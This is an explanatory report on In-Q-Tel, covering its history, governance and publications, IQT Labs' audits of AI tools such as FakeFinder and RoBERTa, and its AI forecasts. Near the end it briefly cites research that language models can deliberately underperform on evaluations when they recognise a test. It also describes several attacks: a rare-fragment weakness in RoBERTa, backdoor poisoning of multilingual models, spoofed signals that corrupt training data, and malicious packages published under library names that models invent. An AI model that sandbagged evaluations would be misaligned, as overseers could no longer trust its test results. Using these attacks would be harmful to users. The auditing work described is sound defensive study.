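# In-Q-Tel's publications: the IQT Quarterly and its writing on AI and emerging technology

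## What is In-Q-Tel, and what has it published?

In-Q-Tel (IQT) is a non-profit investment firm in Virginia that the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) founded in 1999 to bring commercial technology to American intelligence agencies. It buys small stakes in young companies and pays them to adapt their products to government needs. Its best-known early investment was in Keyhole, a mapping company whose software became Google Earth, and it also backed the data-analysis firm Palantir. By 2025, IQT had helped launch more than 800 companies, according to *Meet the CIA-backed venture fund behind Palantir, Anduril* (German, 2025). IQT has also published a technical journal called the IQT Quarterly, audits of AI models, technology forecasts, investment reports, essays and a podcast.

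### Founding, funding and governance

By the late 1990s the CIA had lost money and staff to post-Cold War cuts, and the most useful new technology was coming from start-ups rather than secret laboratories. Reinert (2013), in *In-Q-Tel*, a law-review comment that argues against the CIA's arrangement with IQT, tells the story largely through George Tenet, who became director of central intelligence in 1997 and later wrote that the dot-com revolution "was passing us by". IQT's outside lawyer explained to a National Academies meeting that the start-ups had no interest in government contracts (Smith (2014), in *In-Q-Tel, Strategic Investor for the CIA*). Ruth David, who ran the CIA's science and technology directorate, proposed handing part of the agency's research and development to the private sector. In February 1999 the CIA chartered a private, legally independent corporation to do this, and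 a month later gave it a first contract.

The agencies that IQT serves fund it. Reinert puts its investment funding at about $37 million a year, a figure from a 2005 newspaper report. Business Insider's *Some of the people investing the CIA's money in startups are under scrutiny* put the amount at more than $100 million a year by 2016. German still put it at around $100 million in 2025, when IQT had nearly 200 employees and roughly $1 billion in assets. By the early 2010s, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Department of Homeland Security had joined the CIA in funding IQT.

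According to Smith, a five-year charter sets the terms between IQT and the CIA, and under it the two sign a contract each year with a programme of work attached. An office inside the CIA called the In-Q-Tel Interface Center turns the agency's needs into unclassified "problem sets" and passes them to IQT, which searches the market for companies that might solve them. When IQT finds one, it usually buys shares in the company and, at the same time, pays for licences and development work on the product. In the figures Reinert collected, a typical deal ran from $500,000 to $3 million, and only 15 to 20 per cent of that went on shares. If a company makes a good antenna but the CIA needs it at half the size, for example, IQT can fund the work to shrink it.

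IQT takes modest stakes in companies and keeps any gains for its own further use. An ordinary venture fund raises money from pension funds and similar investors, takes large stakes, and aims to sell them for far more than it paid. Its managers commonly keep a yearly fee of 2 per cent of the fund and 20 per cent of the gains. Steve Bowsher, IQT's chief executive, told German that IQT aims for "pilots and adoptions", meaning tests of a product inside government and then permanent use. Charlie Greenbacker, who led IQT's technical work on AI products, told Tucker (2017) that IQT has a longer horizon than ordinary funds and puts strategy ahead of profit. The founders modelled IQT on the in-house investment arms of companies such as Intel and Disney, which invest to see new technology early.

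The contrast is less sharp for IQT's employees. According to 2005 press accounts cited by Reinert, between 20 and 40 per cent of an employee's salary went into a compulsory fund, which invested one dollar for every three that IQT put into a company, so staff had their own money in the companies they chose.

IQT also looks into about 1,000 companies a year and writes up what it learns for the agencies, including on companies in which it never invests. Bowsher told German that a CIA science chief valued the firm for "no surprises," because whenever someone mentioned a new technology to him, IQT had briefed him on it months before. IQT's public series are a separate and much smaller body of work. The journal is the oldest of them that resembles the briefings.

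### The IQT Quarterly

The IQT Quarterly published short technical articles, at least some of them by outside academics. Its stated purpose was to connect the technology needs of the intelligence community (the US agencies that collect and analyse intelligence) with new commercial technology. A contributor quoted this mission statement in a blog post, *Work featured in IQT Quarterly* (2013). The intended readers were presumably agency staff who wanted to know what technology was coming without reading the research literature.

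Volume 5, number 2, from 2013, included two articles by researchers at George Mason University in Virginia and their co-authors. Both began as full research papers. In the post, the contributor described the Quarterly versions as "significantly shortened and edited" and easy to read. The paper on online communities took up 14 pages (116 to 129) in a cartography journal and three (12 to 14) in the Quarterly, where the article on map data took up five (22 to 26). Both articles concern geographic information supplied by the public rather than official surveyors, so the issue may have had a theme, though two articles are weak evidence of that.

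The first article dealt with communities that exist online and have no territory. The full paper, *Demarcating new boundaries* by Stefanidis, Cotnoir and colleagues, started from the observation that social media posts had become a new source of geographic information. Unlike people who make official maps or volunteer to draw them, people who post are not trying to map anything, but researchers can still harvest their posts to work out where they are and what occupies them. The paper used this information to identify and map worldwide communities that form around an issue of national interest. It compared those communities with the usual attributes of a state, then addressed the practical problems of collecting the location data and drawing a community that has many centres and no border. Its example was Syria, according to the abstract on George Mason University's site (2013).

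The second article assessed volunteered geographic information, which is map data contributed by the public (OpenStreetMap is the best-known example). Its title names two measures of quality, completeness and spatial error. Completeness is the share of real features, such as buildings, that appear on the map. Spatial error is the distance between a feature's mapped position and its true location. A map can do well on one measure and badly on the other, for example by including every school in a city but placing each one fifty metres from its true location.

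It is fairly easy to infer why an intelligence agency would want either article. Syria was in civil war, and a map of who was discussing the war, and from which countries, would show an analyst where outside interest lay. Volunteer maps are most appealing where official maps are old, missing or held by an adversary, but an analyst needs to know how many buildings the volunteers missed before relying on their maps. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which specializes in maps and imagery, was by then one of IQT's funders.

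Neither article is about AI in today's sense. Both come from an earlier stage of the same interest, when the pressing questions were what could be collected from the open internet and how far to trust it.

Beyond this one issue, the journal is hard to trace. The contributors' publication lists mention no other issues and don't say when the journal began or ended. If it published one volume a year, a fifth volume in 2013 would mean it began in about 2009, but this is only an estimate. The lists also don't show whether the Quarterly ever published an issue, or even an article, on machine learning. Until the contents of its other issues are known, the journal can't be used as evidence of what IQT thought about AI in those years.

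### The Quarterly Recap

IQT's website now carries a regular post called the IQT Quarterly Recap, a digest of company news from the marketing staff. It is separate from the IQT Quarterly journal, which carried edited research for technical readers. The recap began with a post covering autumn 2022, in which the communications team wrote that people kept asking what the firm had been doing and where it invested, and that the team would "try something new" and post regular updates.

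The recap for summer 2025 is typical. In-Q-Tel's *IQT Quarterly Recap* (2025) opens with three new investments: Elegen, which makes long strands of DNA without using cells; Rune Technologies, whose AI-based software manages military supplies where connections are poor; and Starcloud, which is building a satellite that carries a cluster of AI chips. It describes each in two or three sentences, in the tone of a product page. It then lists five blog posts and two podcast episodes. One post, from August 7, 2025, covers AI that writes code and the security holes that can come with it. The last part collects news and media appearances by IQT's staff, along with the announcement that the US Army had become a partner.

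The spring 2026 recap keeps the same three parts. In-Q-Tel (2026) announced five investments. One is in Odyssey, a laboratory that develops world models, which are AI systems that learn how the physical world behaves and simulate it in real time. Another is in Mueon, which is redesigning data-centre hardware for AI. The recap lists three of IQT's own publications, two podcast episodes and the previous recap, followed by seven articles and panel appearances in outside venues.

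This is a marked change from the autumn 2022 post, which listed twelve blog entries. Many of those were by engineers reporting on their own experiments with voice recordings, satellite images of Ukraine, camouflage designed to fool image recognition, and audits of language models. Three posts are a small sample, and a recap need not list everything. Still, someone who followed IQT only through its recaps would have learned a good deal in 2022 about how AI systems fail, but in spring 2026 would have learned mostly which companies IQT had invested in.

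A recap is good evidence of where IQT has publicly invested. Its descriptions promote companies that IQT partly owns, so they are weak evidence about whether a technology works.

### The other series

The rest of IQT's public writing appears in several formats, most of them on its main publications page, In-Q-Tel's *knowledge hub*. The mix changes with the news, and a later version of the page, from 2026, leads with a podcast on electricity as the constraint on building AI data centres. A separate list, In-Q-Tel's *National Innovation Policy*, gathers articles and panel appearances by staff. The table gives examples, and each date is for the example, not the whole series.

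| Series | Dated example | Subject | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab blog posts and papers | Autumn 2022 | Audits of AI models, data processing, software security | In-Q-Tel |
| Staff articles and panels elsewhere | September and November 2023 | Biology and AI; the US bioeconomy | In-Q-Tel |
| Essays on defence and industry | July to October 2025 | Deterrence, nuclear energy, the defence industrial base | In-Q-Tel |
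| Year-ahead forecast | For 2026 | Emerging technologies, start-ups and venture capital | In-Q-Tel |
| Technology explainers | 2026 | World models and robotics | In-Q-Tel |
| Investment analysis | Data for 2020–2024 | "Capital Stack Analysis" of US biotechnology funding | In-Q-Tel |
| Podcast | *The Intersection* (2022), *IQT Explains* (2025–2026) | Interviews with founders, investors and officials | In-Q-Tel, In-Q-Tel |
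| Newsletter on Substack | By late 2025 | Updates on technology and investment | In-Q-Tel |

These sources differ greatly in how strong a claim they can support. The lab posts describe work that a reader can examine and dispute. They come from IQT Labs, the firm's applied research group, which also built the war-gaming software Snow Globe. The Capital Stack Analysis also draws on something countable, five years of private and public investment in engineering biology, from basic technologies to finished products. The year-ahead forecast collects the judgement of IQT's technologists and investors. A podcast episode is usually a conversation between an IQT employee and a guest, who may run a company with something to sell.

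IQT staff also write for outside publications. Andrea Brennan, deputy director of IQT Labs, contributed to the December 2025 issue of *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal.

### What stays out of public view

A 2016 conference programme is the clearest sign that IQT produced AI analysis it did not publish. In February of that year, the firm held its fourteenth annual summit for the heads of companies it had invested in, over three days in San Jose, California. The speakers included the director of the FBI and the deputy secretary of defense. The Intercept put the programme online that April as *In-Q-Tel CEO Summit* (2016). It lists an optional introduction to IQT on the first afternoon, which included an item titled "Market Survey: Deep Learning". Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, is the technique behind nearly all of today's AI. The item's speakers were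 Sriram Chandrasekar from IQT's laboratory Lab41, Greenbacker from the technical staff and Dan Gwak from investments.

The pages bear the footer "Not for further distribution", but probably contain nothing classified. Zarya (2016), in *These Hot Tech Companies Are in the CIA's Secret Investment Portfolio*, called the document a brochure, and IQT had prepared it for a gathering full of company executives. The programme's outline of how IQT invests lists surveying markets as a regular step, along with assessing the agencies' needs and examining candidate companies, so a market survey was a routine product. IQT had one on deep learning by early 2016 and thought it suitable for an audience of newcomers. The programme gives the survey's title and speakers but not its conclusions.

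The programme describes one exhibiting portfolio company's product as protection for computers "through artificial intelligence" and another's as a next-generation machine learning platform. Naveen Rao, chief executive of the AI company Nervana Systems, was among the speakers that week. These details show that IQT was paying attention to neural networks in 2016, but not how much it expected of them.

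IQT's finances are also only partly public. As a non-profit, it files public annual tax returns. Dugan (2021), writing in Fortune about a return that showed $1.6 million paid to the encrypted-messaging company Wickr for development work, compared the filings to the coded number broadcasts that spies once used, which anyone could hear but which were of little use without the key. IQT keeps some of its investments secret and declined to give German a total, which he estimated from 25 years of returns to be at least $1.8 billion. Outside assessments are also scarce. A panel of business executives reviewed the firm in 2001, when it was two years old, and found that the likely benefit to the CIA outweighed the risk. Reinert found no full independent study between then and 2013.

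The most serious public criticism of IQT's governance came from a 2016 Wall Street Journal investigation. According to Business Insider's summary, nearly half of IQT's 11 trustees had connections to companies that IQT had funded. The Journal counted at least 17 investments in which a trustee had a financial stake, and in three cases a trustee sat on the boards of both IQT and the company. IQT's rules allowed trustees to recommend a business in which they had an interest, provided they disclosed the interest to IQT and the CIA and then stayed out of reviews and votes on the business. IQT replied that such conflicts are hard to avoid because finding the best technology means working with people who have deep connections in the industry.

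That reply has some merit. A board of people with no ties to technology companies would be poor at judging them, and Business Insider's summary of the Journal's count includes no finding that any trustee broke the rules. But the public does not see disclosures made to IQT and the CIA, and the rules concern investment decisions. A reader who finds a favourable account of a portfolio company in a recap or podcast cannot tell from it whether a trustee also owns part of the company.

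## What did IQT Labs find when it audited AI models?

IQT Labs audited three AI tools between June 2021 and January 2023: FakeFinder, which predicts whether a video is a deepfake; RoBERTa, a language model that Facebook (now Meta) released in 2019; and SkyScan, which photographs and labels aircraft. The auditors found that FakeFinder's models had learned from only one kind of fake and made more mistakes on videos of people from some racial groups than others. RoBERTa recognized names from most languages well, but a rare string of characters could make it miss them. These models are now several generations old, but newer models still have some of the same problems.

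### Why IQT Labs began auditing

In June 2020 American intelligence agencies finished the first version of a joint guide to using AI, the *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community*. It consists mostly of questions for staff who build, buy or use AI. According to its section on bias, agencies want some bias in their systems, since they design models to focus on particular foreign targets and to limit the use of data on Americans. The concern is therefore "undesired bias", which could weaken an analysis, harm individuals or affect civil liberties. Staff should ask which metrics are correct, how much bias they will accept, and whether anyone has checked the system for biased results. The guide includes no test for answering these questions and no level of bias that should stop a project.

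This was partly deliberate, as the introduction says the guide "is not a checklist". Souleles, who spoke for the framework in C4ISRNET's *Intel community releases framework for ethically using artificial intelligence* (2020), compared understanding bias in data to the judgement analysts already apply to uncertain sources. But the gap was a practical problem for people who had to approve a particular tool. Andrea Brennen's *Five Key Lessons for Auditing AI* explains that IQT Labs set up an AI assurance programme in spring 2021 to fill that gap. AI assurance aims to give justified confidence that a system behaves as its users need, and auditing is one part of it.

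IQT Labs also worked with BNH.AI, a law firm that specialises in AI, to collect 169 AI failures that the news media had reported between 1988 and 2021. Brennen and Ashley report in *What happened when we audited a deepfake detection tool called FakeFinder* that 95 per cent were unintentional and happened because people had skipped tests, misread results or expected too much of a tool. News reports probably undercount attacks, since victims have reasons to hide them. Still, the figure supports the team's decision to examine ethics and user experience as well as bias and security.

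### FakeFinder

Brennen and Ryan Ashley, a software engineer, audited FakeFinder from July to September 2021, with BNH.AI advising. Their own colleagues had built the tool, which runs a video through six detector models from outside developers and displays the predictions together. Five of the six had finished at the top of a Facebook contest that drew more than 35,000 entries.

The auditors looked at the contest's training videos and concluded that every one labelled "fake" was a face swap, in which one person's face appears on another person's body. Facebook had not told the contestants this, and FakeFinder's users could not learn it from the tool's description or interface. An analyst could therefore upload a video faked by another method, get a low score and take the video for genuine.

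Later accounts state this finding more strongly than the original post did. Brennen wrote in 2023 that many models trained on the contest data failed to find other kinds of deepfake. Brennen and Ashley had originally inferred this limit from the training data. They noted that Facebook's own test videos included other manipulations, and that they could not tell which kinds FakeFinder would catch. The lack of any warning to users is the better-supported part of the finding.

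For the bias tests, the team labelled the people in a small sample of the contest videos by apparent race and sex. *Do deepfakes discriminate?*, by Brennen and Ashley, describes how BNH.AI then tested two of the six detectors. One test used the four-fifths rule, a standard from American discrimination law. Under this rule, a detector should catch fakes in each other racial group at least four-fifths as often as it catches them among White faces. The other tests compared error rates between groups and checked whether differences in the scores were statistically significant.

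Both detectors fell below four-fifths for South Asian faces, which the auditors attributed to too few examples. The largest gap was in false positives, where a detector calls a genuine video fake. One detector's false-positive rate for East Asian faces was 6.44 times its rate for White faces.

A ratio like this can vary widely when the sample is small, and the auditors acknowledged that their labels might not match how the people saw themselves. But Facebook's researchers had already reported that the contest winners did worse on people with darker skin, so the uneven performance was not surprising. The audit didn't establish how biased FakeFinder was as a whole, because the auditors didn't test four of its detectors and combining six predictions might reduce the bias of any one. Brennen and Ashley recommended fixing the bias before anyone relied on the tool. They also found security holes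 that could have let an outsider take over the system, which they described as a prototype.

### The ethical matrix

The team used an "ethical matrix", a method from the writers Cathy O'Neil and Hanna Gunn, to judge which errors matter, because error rates alone do not show this. The team has to fill in every cell of a table whose rows are the groups of people the tool could affect and whose columns are autonomy, well-being and justice.

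In *An "ethical matrix" for FakeFinder*, Brennen and Ashley imagined an intelligence analyst sorting through online videos. The rows of their matrix included the analysts, the developers and the people who appear in the videos. When the team considered justice for the people in the videos, it saw that errors might fall more heavily on some races, which the bias tests then examined. The team showed the matrix to a lawyer, a disinformation expert, an AI policy specialist and a media ethicist, and afterwards added two groups it had overlooked: people who watch news media and people who make videos.

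For its RoBERTa audit, IQT Labs (2022) searched the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, for past failures of language models and used them to build the matrix.

Even so, the ethics part of the audit was difficult. RoBERTa is a language model pretrained on large amounts of text for others to adapt. It has no interface and no single purpose. Brennen told the science writer Shannon Fischer that assessing its ethics was like assessing the ethics of a hammer (Fischer, in *Interrogating RoBERTa*).

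### RoBERTa and the names in novels

The team chose to test named entity recognition, the task of finding the names of people, places and organisations in text. It imagined an analyst who wants a list of everyone mentioned in a set of documents. If the model missed Arabic names more often than English ones, people with Arabic names would be more likely to be missing from the list.

In *Saisiyat is where it is at! Auditing multi-lingual AI models*, Calix and Ben-Joseph used 13 classic novels with each mention of a character already marked. They replaced the characters' names with names common in other languages and ran the text through XLM-RoBERTa, a version of RoBERTa trained on about 100 languages.

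*Anne of Green Gables* was one of the novels. In the Russian run, a sentence such as "Anne opened the window" might become "Ольга opened the window", with the Russian spelling of Olga. The model marks words in the altered book as names. The auditors then divide its recall, the share of the names that it found, by its recall with English names. Suppose the book has 1,000 mentions of names, and the model finds 900 of them with English names and 810 with Russian ones (these figures are invented). The ratio is 810/900, or 0.9. The auditors used the four-fifths rule here too, so a ratio above 0.8 passed, and in this example they would record no bias. The model would fail if it found fewer than 720 of the Russian names.

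The team expected to find bias, but the model passed with all the widely spoken languages. It failed only when the team tried rarer languages and reached Saisiyat, which is spoken by a small community in Taiwan and was not in the training data.

Passing this test provides only modest assurance. The model could find 19 per cent fewer Arabic names than English ones and still pass, and that gap may be too large for an analyst looking for one particular person. The test also kept the text around the names in English, so it gives little idea of how the model would handle a document written in Russian.

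Calix and Ben-Joseph then looked for the cause. Language models break words into fragments, and the Saisiyat names contained an unusual one made up of a colon, a vertical bar and an apostrophe. Adding this fragment to names from other languages lowered recall for all of them, while adding "son", a common ending in English surnames, raised it. The model recognised "Sofíason" more reliably than "Sofía", for example. It seemed to rely more on familiar pieces inside a name than on the grammar around it.

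This follow-up is better evidence than the original result because it changes one thing, adding a fragment, and measures the effect. A team that keeps trying languages until one fails is likely to find a failure eventually. But the fragment is all punctuation, which might confuse the model whatever language it came from. IQT Labs called the weakness a "backdoor", though that word usually means a flaw someone planted during training, and nobody planted this one. In practice, people could exploit the weakness to hide a name from automated searches by adding strange characters to it.

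The sentiment test used a similar model, RoBERTa Base. The model filled in the blank in the sentence "[name] is carefully holding a ___", and a separate system scored the result from −1 (most negative) to 1. Armenian, Azerbaijani, Korean and Arabic names had negative average scores. With the Saisiyat fragment attached, so did names from every language except Indonesian. IQT Labs concluded that RoBERTa tends to give rare names negative sentiment.

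The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The scoring system also processed the names, and it rated "Satan is carefully holding a baby" as very negative, so some or all of the effect may have come from the scorer and not from RoBERTa. The test used only one sentence, but it does show that two models linked together can treat people differently because of their names, which would matter if a company used such a chain to sort job applications.

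### A flaw in Jupyter

RoBERTa is not a complete product, so for the security audit Ashley examined software that people would probably use with it. He chose Jupyter Notebook, a free program in which millions of people write and run code. On April 25, 2022, while trying to reproduce an older, known attack, he found a new flaw that exposed files the program should have protected. He later realised that he had been running the old attack incorrectly and would have missed the flaw if he had run it correctly.

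According to IQT Labs' case study, also titled *Interrogating RoBERTa*, Ashley spent a week confirming the problem and then reported it privately to Jupyter's developers. They verified it, found the same fault in a related program, Jupyter Server, and issued a security advisory for each program. Ashley wrote the fix with their feedback. IQT Labs' rules call for keeping a flaw private for 60 to 90 days so that developers have time to fix it, but this fix took only seven weeks.

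IQT Labs presented the flaw as one that might affect millions of people, but the number of people who use a program is a poor guide to how much damage a flaw in it can do. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2022-29238* (2022), published on June 14, describes this flaw as "of relatively low impact" because only someone with authorised access could exploit it. Ubuntu's page on *CVE-2022-29238* (2022) lists a severity score of 4.3 out of 10.

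### SkyScan and the five lessons

IQT Labs also built the third tool, SkyScan, which photographs passing aircraft and labels each picture using the signal the aircraft broadcasts. This produces training data for image-recognition models. *IQT Labs releases audit report of SkyScan* describes ten attacks that Ashley, Brennen and colleagues staged on the tool, some using false GPS or aircraft signals. A false signal could make SkyScan mislabel a photograph, and a model trained on the photographs could then learn the mistake.

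Brennen drew five lessons from the three audits, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Brennen argues that, to avoid groupthink, an audit team needs more than data scientists and should assume from the start that the tool is flawed. The SkyScan audit supports the advice on staffing, since some of the attacks depended on one member's knowledge of hardware. Assuming flaws is risky, though, because a team that is sure it will find bias may keep testing until it does. The Saisiyat search came close to this, but the follow-up experiment made up for it.

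The recommendation with the strongest support is to audit the use case as well as the model. The RoBERTa team could not say how much a missed name would matter until it had imagined an analyst who needed that name. Brennen told Fischer that the group would probably audit only complete tools in the future.

**Go beyond accuracy.** FakeFinder's detectors had beaten thousands of rivals on accuracy, and one of them still had the sixfold gap in false positives.

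**Brennen recommends checking all the software around the model**, because attackers tend to take the easiest way in. The audits of FakeFinder and RoBERTa both found security flaws in ordinary software, although the Jupyter flaw was minor. IQT Labs' count of past failures suggests that accidents deserve at least as much attention as attacks.

The recommendation to look for blind spots that users can't see rests entirely on the face-swap finding. That finding supports it well, because a single line in the interface would have removed most of the danger.

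### Evaluation authorities

Each audit took months and covered one system. In *Is your AI a "Clever Hans"?*, McGregor, Brennen and Hostetler proposed turning audits into software, because a first audit is expensive but rerunning it as software costs almost nothing. They suggested that trusted organisations, which they called evaluation authorities, should maintain these tests. Chadda (2023) pitched the idea to IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency, as a "Consumer Reports" for AI models.

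The test data must stay secret, or developers will train their models to pass the test without fixing the underlying problem. *AI Evaluation Authorities* (Chadda, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) describes a design in which a developer uploads a model to an authority, which runs it on hidden data and releases only summary results. Because the data is secret, developers do not learn exactly which cases their model got wrong, and outsiders cannot check whether the test is any good.

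Chadda and colleagues tried this with the name-swapping test, on three models that others had adapted for named entity recognition. The system produced a dated report comparing how well each model recognised names from different languages. They recommended none of the three, because the best choice depends on the languages a user needs. They also ran six sizes of ResNet, an image-recognition model, on blurred pictures to show that the system could handle other tasks, and charted how performance fell as the blur increased.

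The case study showed that one audit could be rerun on several models, but it gave much less support to the claim that such tests can prevent real incidents. Chadda and colleagues cited three failures on Facebook, including one in which the platform did not flag propaganda about the terrorist group al-Shabaab in Arabic, Somali and Kiswahili. They had no access to Facebook's systems, so they could only guess that name recognition caused the failures. The three incidents also seem to have depended on the names of news outlets, a landmark and an organisation, while the test covered only the names of people.

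### What carries over to current models

Deepfake detectors still have the weaknesses that IQT Labs found in 2021. WITNESS (2025), a human rights group, reported continuing problems with fairness and with fakes unlike those in a tool's training data. In *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?* (Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues, 2026), professional investigators tested six public tools on images. The forensic tools caught most fakes but also flagged many genuine pictures, while the AI classifiers flagged few genuine pictures but missed many fakes. The investigators outperformed all six tools.

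Performance also remained uneven across languages after RoBERTa. *OpenNER 1.0* (2024) combined 36 collections of text in 52 languages, with the names marked by people, which avoids the artificial mix of foreign names and English prose. No single model did best in every language, and the two large language models in the comparison still had much room to improve. Newer models may well do better. Rare fragments can still cause trouble, too. In *Char-mander Use mBackdoor! A Study of Cross-lingual Backdoor Attacks in Multilingual LLMs*, Beniwal, Panda and colleagues used rare words as triggers for backdoors that spread from one language to others. But they planted the backdoors in the training data, so their result does not confirm IQT Labs' finding.

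The one-off audit has held up less well, because it describes a single version of a system and developers now replace their models every few months. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that separate audits may find real problems but do not allow comparisons between systems. They favour repeated checks by outsiders, covering how a system was built as well as what it produces. By that standard, IQT Labs' independence was limited, since it had built two of the three tools it audited.

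Britain's AI Security Institute comes closest to an evaluation authority today. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that the institute has tested more than 30 leading models and found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-5 that the company fixed before release. Unlike the authority that Chadda and colleagues designed, the institute publishes its methods.

Secret testing is harder with commercial models because their owners almost never give evaluators a copy, and sending questions to the company's servers reveals the test. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an August 2026 trial of a method that kept the questions hidden from the model's owner. The trial used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model.

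*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites research showing that language models can deliberately underperform on evaluations, a problem that did not arise with RoBERTa. Hidden questions stop a developer from preparing a model for the test, but they don't prevent deliberate underperformance, because the model may still recognise that it is being tested.

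## What has IQT predicted about AI, and was it right?

IQT's writers have usually been right about the direction of AI but have underestimated its speed. In 2021 two researchers at IQT Labs argued that AI would struggle with work that needs deliberation. In March 2026 IQT wrote that tools able to lay out a chip on their own were unlikely before 2028. AI agents have since done work that needs deliberation and, on a plain reading of the 2026 prediction, have laid out a chip on their own. Few of IQT's other predictions include a date, a number or a probability, so it is hard to say what would have proved them wrong.

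### Fast and slow thinking, 2021

In the 2021 Defense One article *What AI Can and Cannot Do for the Intelligence Community*, IQT Labs data scientists Zigfried Hampel-Arias and John Speed Meyers offered senior officials a rule for deciding where AI was worth the money. They expected AI to help with three of the six steps in the intelligence cycle (collecting, processing and analysing information) and to struggle with the other three (planning what to collect, communicating the results and evaluating whether the effort was worthwhile).

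The rule came from a 2016 textbook by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, who thought deep learning suited tasks that link an input to an output and that a person can do quickly. Hampel-Arias and Meyers called these "thinking fast" tasks, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Spotting aircraft in a satellite photograph is one, but deciding whether to buy the satellite and judging whether a build-up of aircraft means a surprise attack are "thinking slow" tasks. Hampel-Arias and Meyers therefore disagreed with Zachary Tyson, a former analyst who doubted that analysts would stay central to the link between intelligence and policy. Hampel-Arias wrote in a summary on his own website, *What AI Can and Cannot do for the IC*, that seasoned analysts were "in no danger of being replaced by general AI".

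IQT warned that a model trained only on airliners can't identify a MiG-29 fighter. That warning has held up well, and IQT Labs' audit of FakeFinder found the same kind of gap later that year.

The limit on slow thinking has not held. Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text from the text before it, which is very close to the textbook's fast task. But a model that repeats this step thousands of times can write out a plan, try it, read the result and change course. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an agent that designed a complete processor in 12 hours from a 219-word brief, which is slow thinking. Intelligence agencies have also begun to use AI for this kind of work. According to Keenan, a commentator on the Times of Israel's blog site, the CIA has prototyped AI-generated assessments and produced at least one intelligence product with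 AI's help.

Hampel-Arias and Meyers hedged by calling their rule a hypothesis, adding "at least not yet", and inviting rebuttals written with GPT-3, then a leading language model. The rule fairly described the tools of January 2021, but it was a poor basis for several years of spending. Their doubt about evaluation is harder to judge, because people rarely agree afterwards on whether a satellite was worth buying.

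### "No false dawn", 2024

Three years later, IQT's chief executive, Bowsher, was far more optimistic. In *AI and the New World of Security Innovation*, he wrote that he had seen "countless false dawns" of AI in the past decade but that this time was different because storage had become cheap, graphics chips could handle the training, and the algorithms had improved. The essay is undated, but In-Q-Tel's recap for summer 2024 lists it among that quarter's posts.

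Bowsher described the agencies' problem as "filter failure" rather than "information overload", because he thought the lack of a good way to sort material mattered more than its volume. He proposed AI assistants that would pick out key facts, translate foreign material and automate some gathering and dissemination. Dissemination was one of the steps that Hampel-Arias and Meyers had expected to resist machine learning. Bowsher also expected models trained on people's past behaviour to predict what they would do next, so that agencies could target their collection.

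Bowsher's general prediction was right, since AI kept advancing after 2024. His specific predictions are too vague to check, because he didn't say how much faster analysts would find information. His claim about predicting behaviour is the weakest. The 2021 article warned that models do badly on rare events, and the acts an agency most wants to foresee, such as an invasion, are rare. Bowsher gave no evidence that newer models had overcome this problem.

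### AI-written code, 2025

IQT's worries about generative AI have centred on cybersecurity. In autumn 2023 it began a four-part series on how tools that write text and code would help attackers as well as defenders. *Catching Vibes and Vulns* (Bocknek and Lewis, 2025), an IQT post from August 7, 2025, discusses the security risk of "vibe coding", in which someone with no training describes a program in plain language and an AI model writes it.

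Most programs import libraries, ready-made code that other people have put in public collections. Models write import statements because their training data contains many of them, but sometimes the library they name doesn't exist. Suppose a model's code imports "easy-page-reader" (a name invented for this example). An attacker who notices that models often produce this name can publish a malicious library under it. The next person whose AI tool writes the same line will then install the attacker's code without making any visible mistake.

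Bocknek and Lewis labelled this attack hypothetical and gave no figures for how often it happens. They also warned that companies would accumulate code that is hard to repair, and suggested that organisations begin with senior technical staff working on experimental products. The mechanism they describe is sound, but it is still unclear whether vibe coding adds to the number of vulnerabilities, as they suggested it might. Lawfare reports that AI experts no longer know whether AI-generated code is safer or riskier than human code, or just vulnerable in different ways. A fair test would count the flaws in comparable programs written by people and by models, and researchers would need to repeat it with each new generation of models.

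### World models, February 2026

IQT turned to "physical AI" in *What Is Physical AI?* (Waite and Golota, February 4, 2026). The term means systems that learn how the physical world works and can apply this to many tasks. The paper divides such a system into three layers. One connects it to the world through sensors and motors, one, called the world model, interprets what the sensors pick up, and one chooses actions. The paper puts the world model at the core.

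Bekele, Golota and Schaeffer (2026), in *What's Next*, followed on February 25 with a post on world models alone. A world model predicts how a scene will change and how each possible action would affect it. They gave the example of Tesla, which simulates what could happen on the road to compare turning with accelerating before a car does either. They called world models "a foundational ingredient" of physical AI, and expected the near-term gains to come from systems that gradually gain capabilities rather than from one general-purpose robot.

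They also warned that a system that plans from its own predictions can compound an early error. They recommended testing such a system first in simulation and then in restricted real settings, with safety measures at each stage.

Others shared IQT's interest. In May, Fortune (2026) described several start-ups with world models, including Niantic Spatial, which uses more than 30 billion images and scans, largely from Pokémon Go players. Stanford HAI suggested that a world model could combine forecasts about roads, power and hospitals for someone directing a disaster response. *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models* (Tran, 2026) made the security case in July. This interest does not show that the technology works. "Foundational" would be right if robots and vehicles with world models came to outperform those without them in ordinary use, but it is too early to judge that.

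### The forecast for 2026

IQT's fullest set of predictions is *IQT's Look at the Year Ahead*. IQT's *Quarterly Recap Blog* dates the forecast to March 11, 2026, ten weeks into the year.

The forecast sorts eleven trends by maturity. "Nascent" trends are only now emerging, "accelerating" ones may have existed in 2025 and should gain momentum, and "transforming" ones may already have had a large effect and should spread further. The levels don't indicate how confident IQT is in each trend, and IQT gives no probabilities. All four transforming trends concern AI. The table lists the claims about AI and its power supply, with a reasonable test for each.

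| Claim | Level | What would count as success | Date or threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labs will invest heavily in new training methods | Transforming | Higher spending on such methods, and models that finish more work unaided | None beyond the year |
| AI agents will spread in cyber defence and attack | Transforming | Faster and larger attacks by less skilled people | None beyond the year |
| Companies will use offensive software to test their own defences | Transforming | Spending moves from outside testers to software | None beyond the year |
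| AI-led firms will speed up drug discovery and draw investors | Transforming | Shorter, cheaper early research; more funding for automated laboratories | None beyond the year |
| AI tools will make chip design easier to enter | Accelerating | Smaller or less expert teams produce working designs | None beyond the year |
| Tools that lay out chips independently are unlikely before 2028 | Accelerating | No such tool by the end of 2027 | 2028 |
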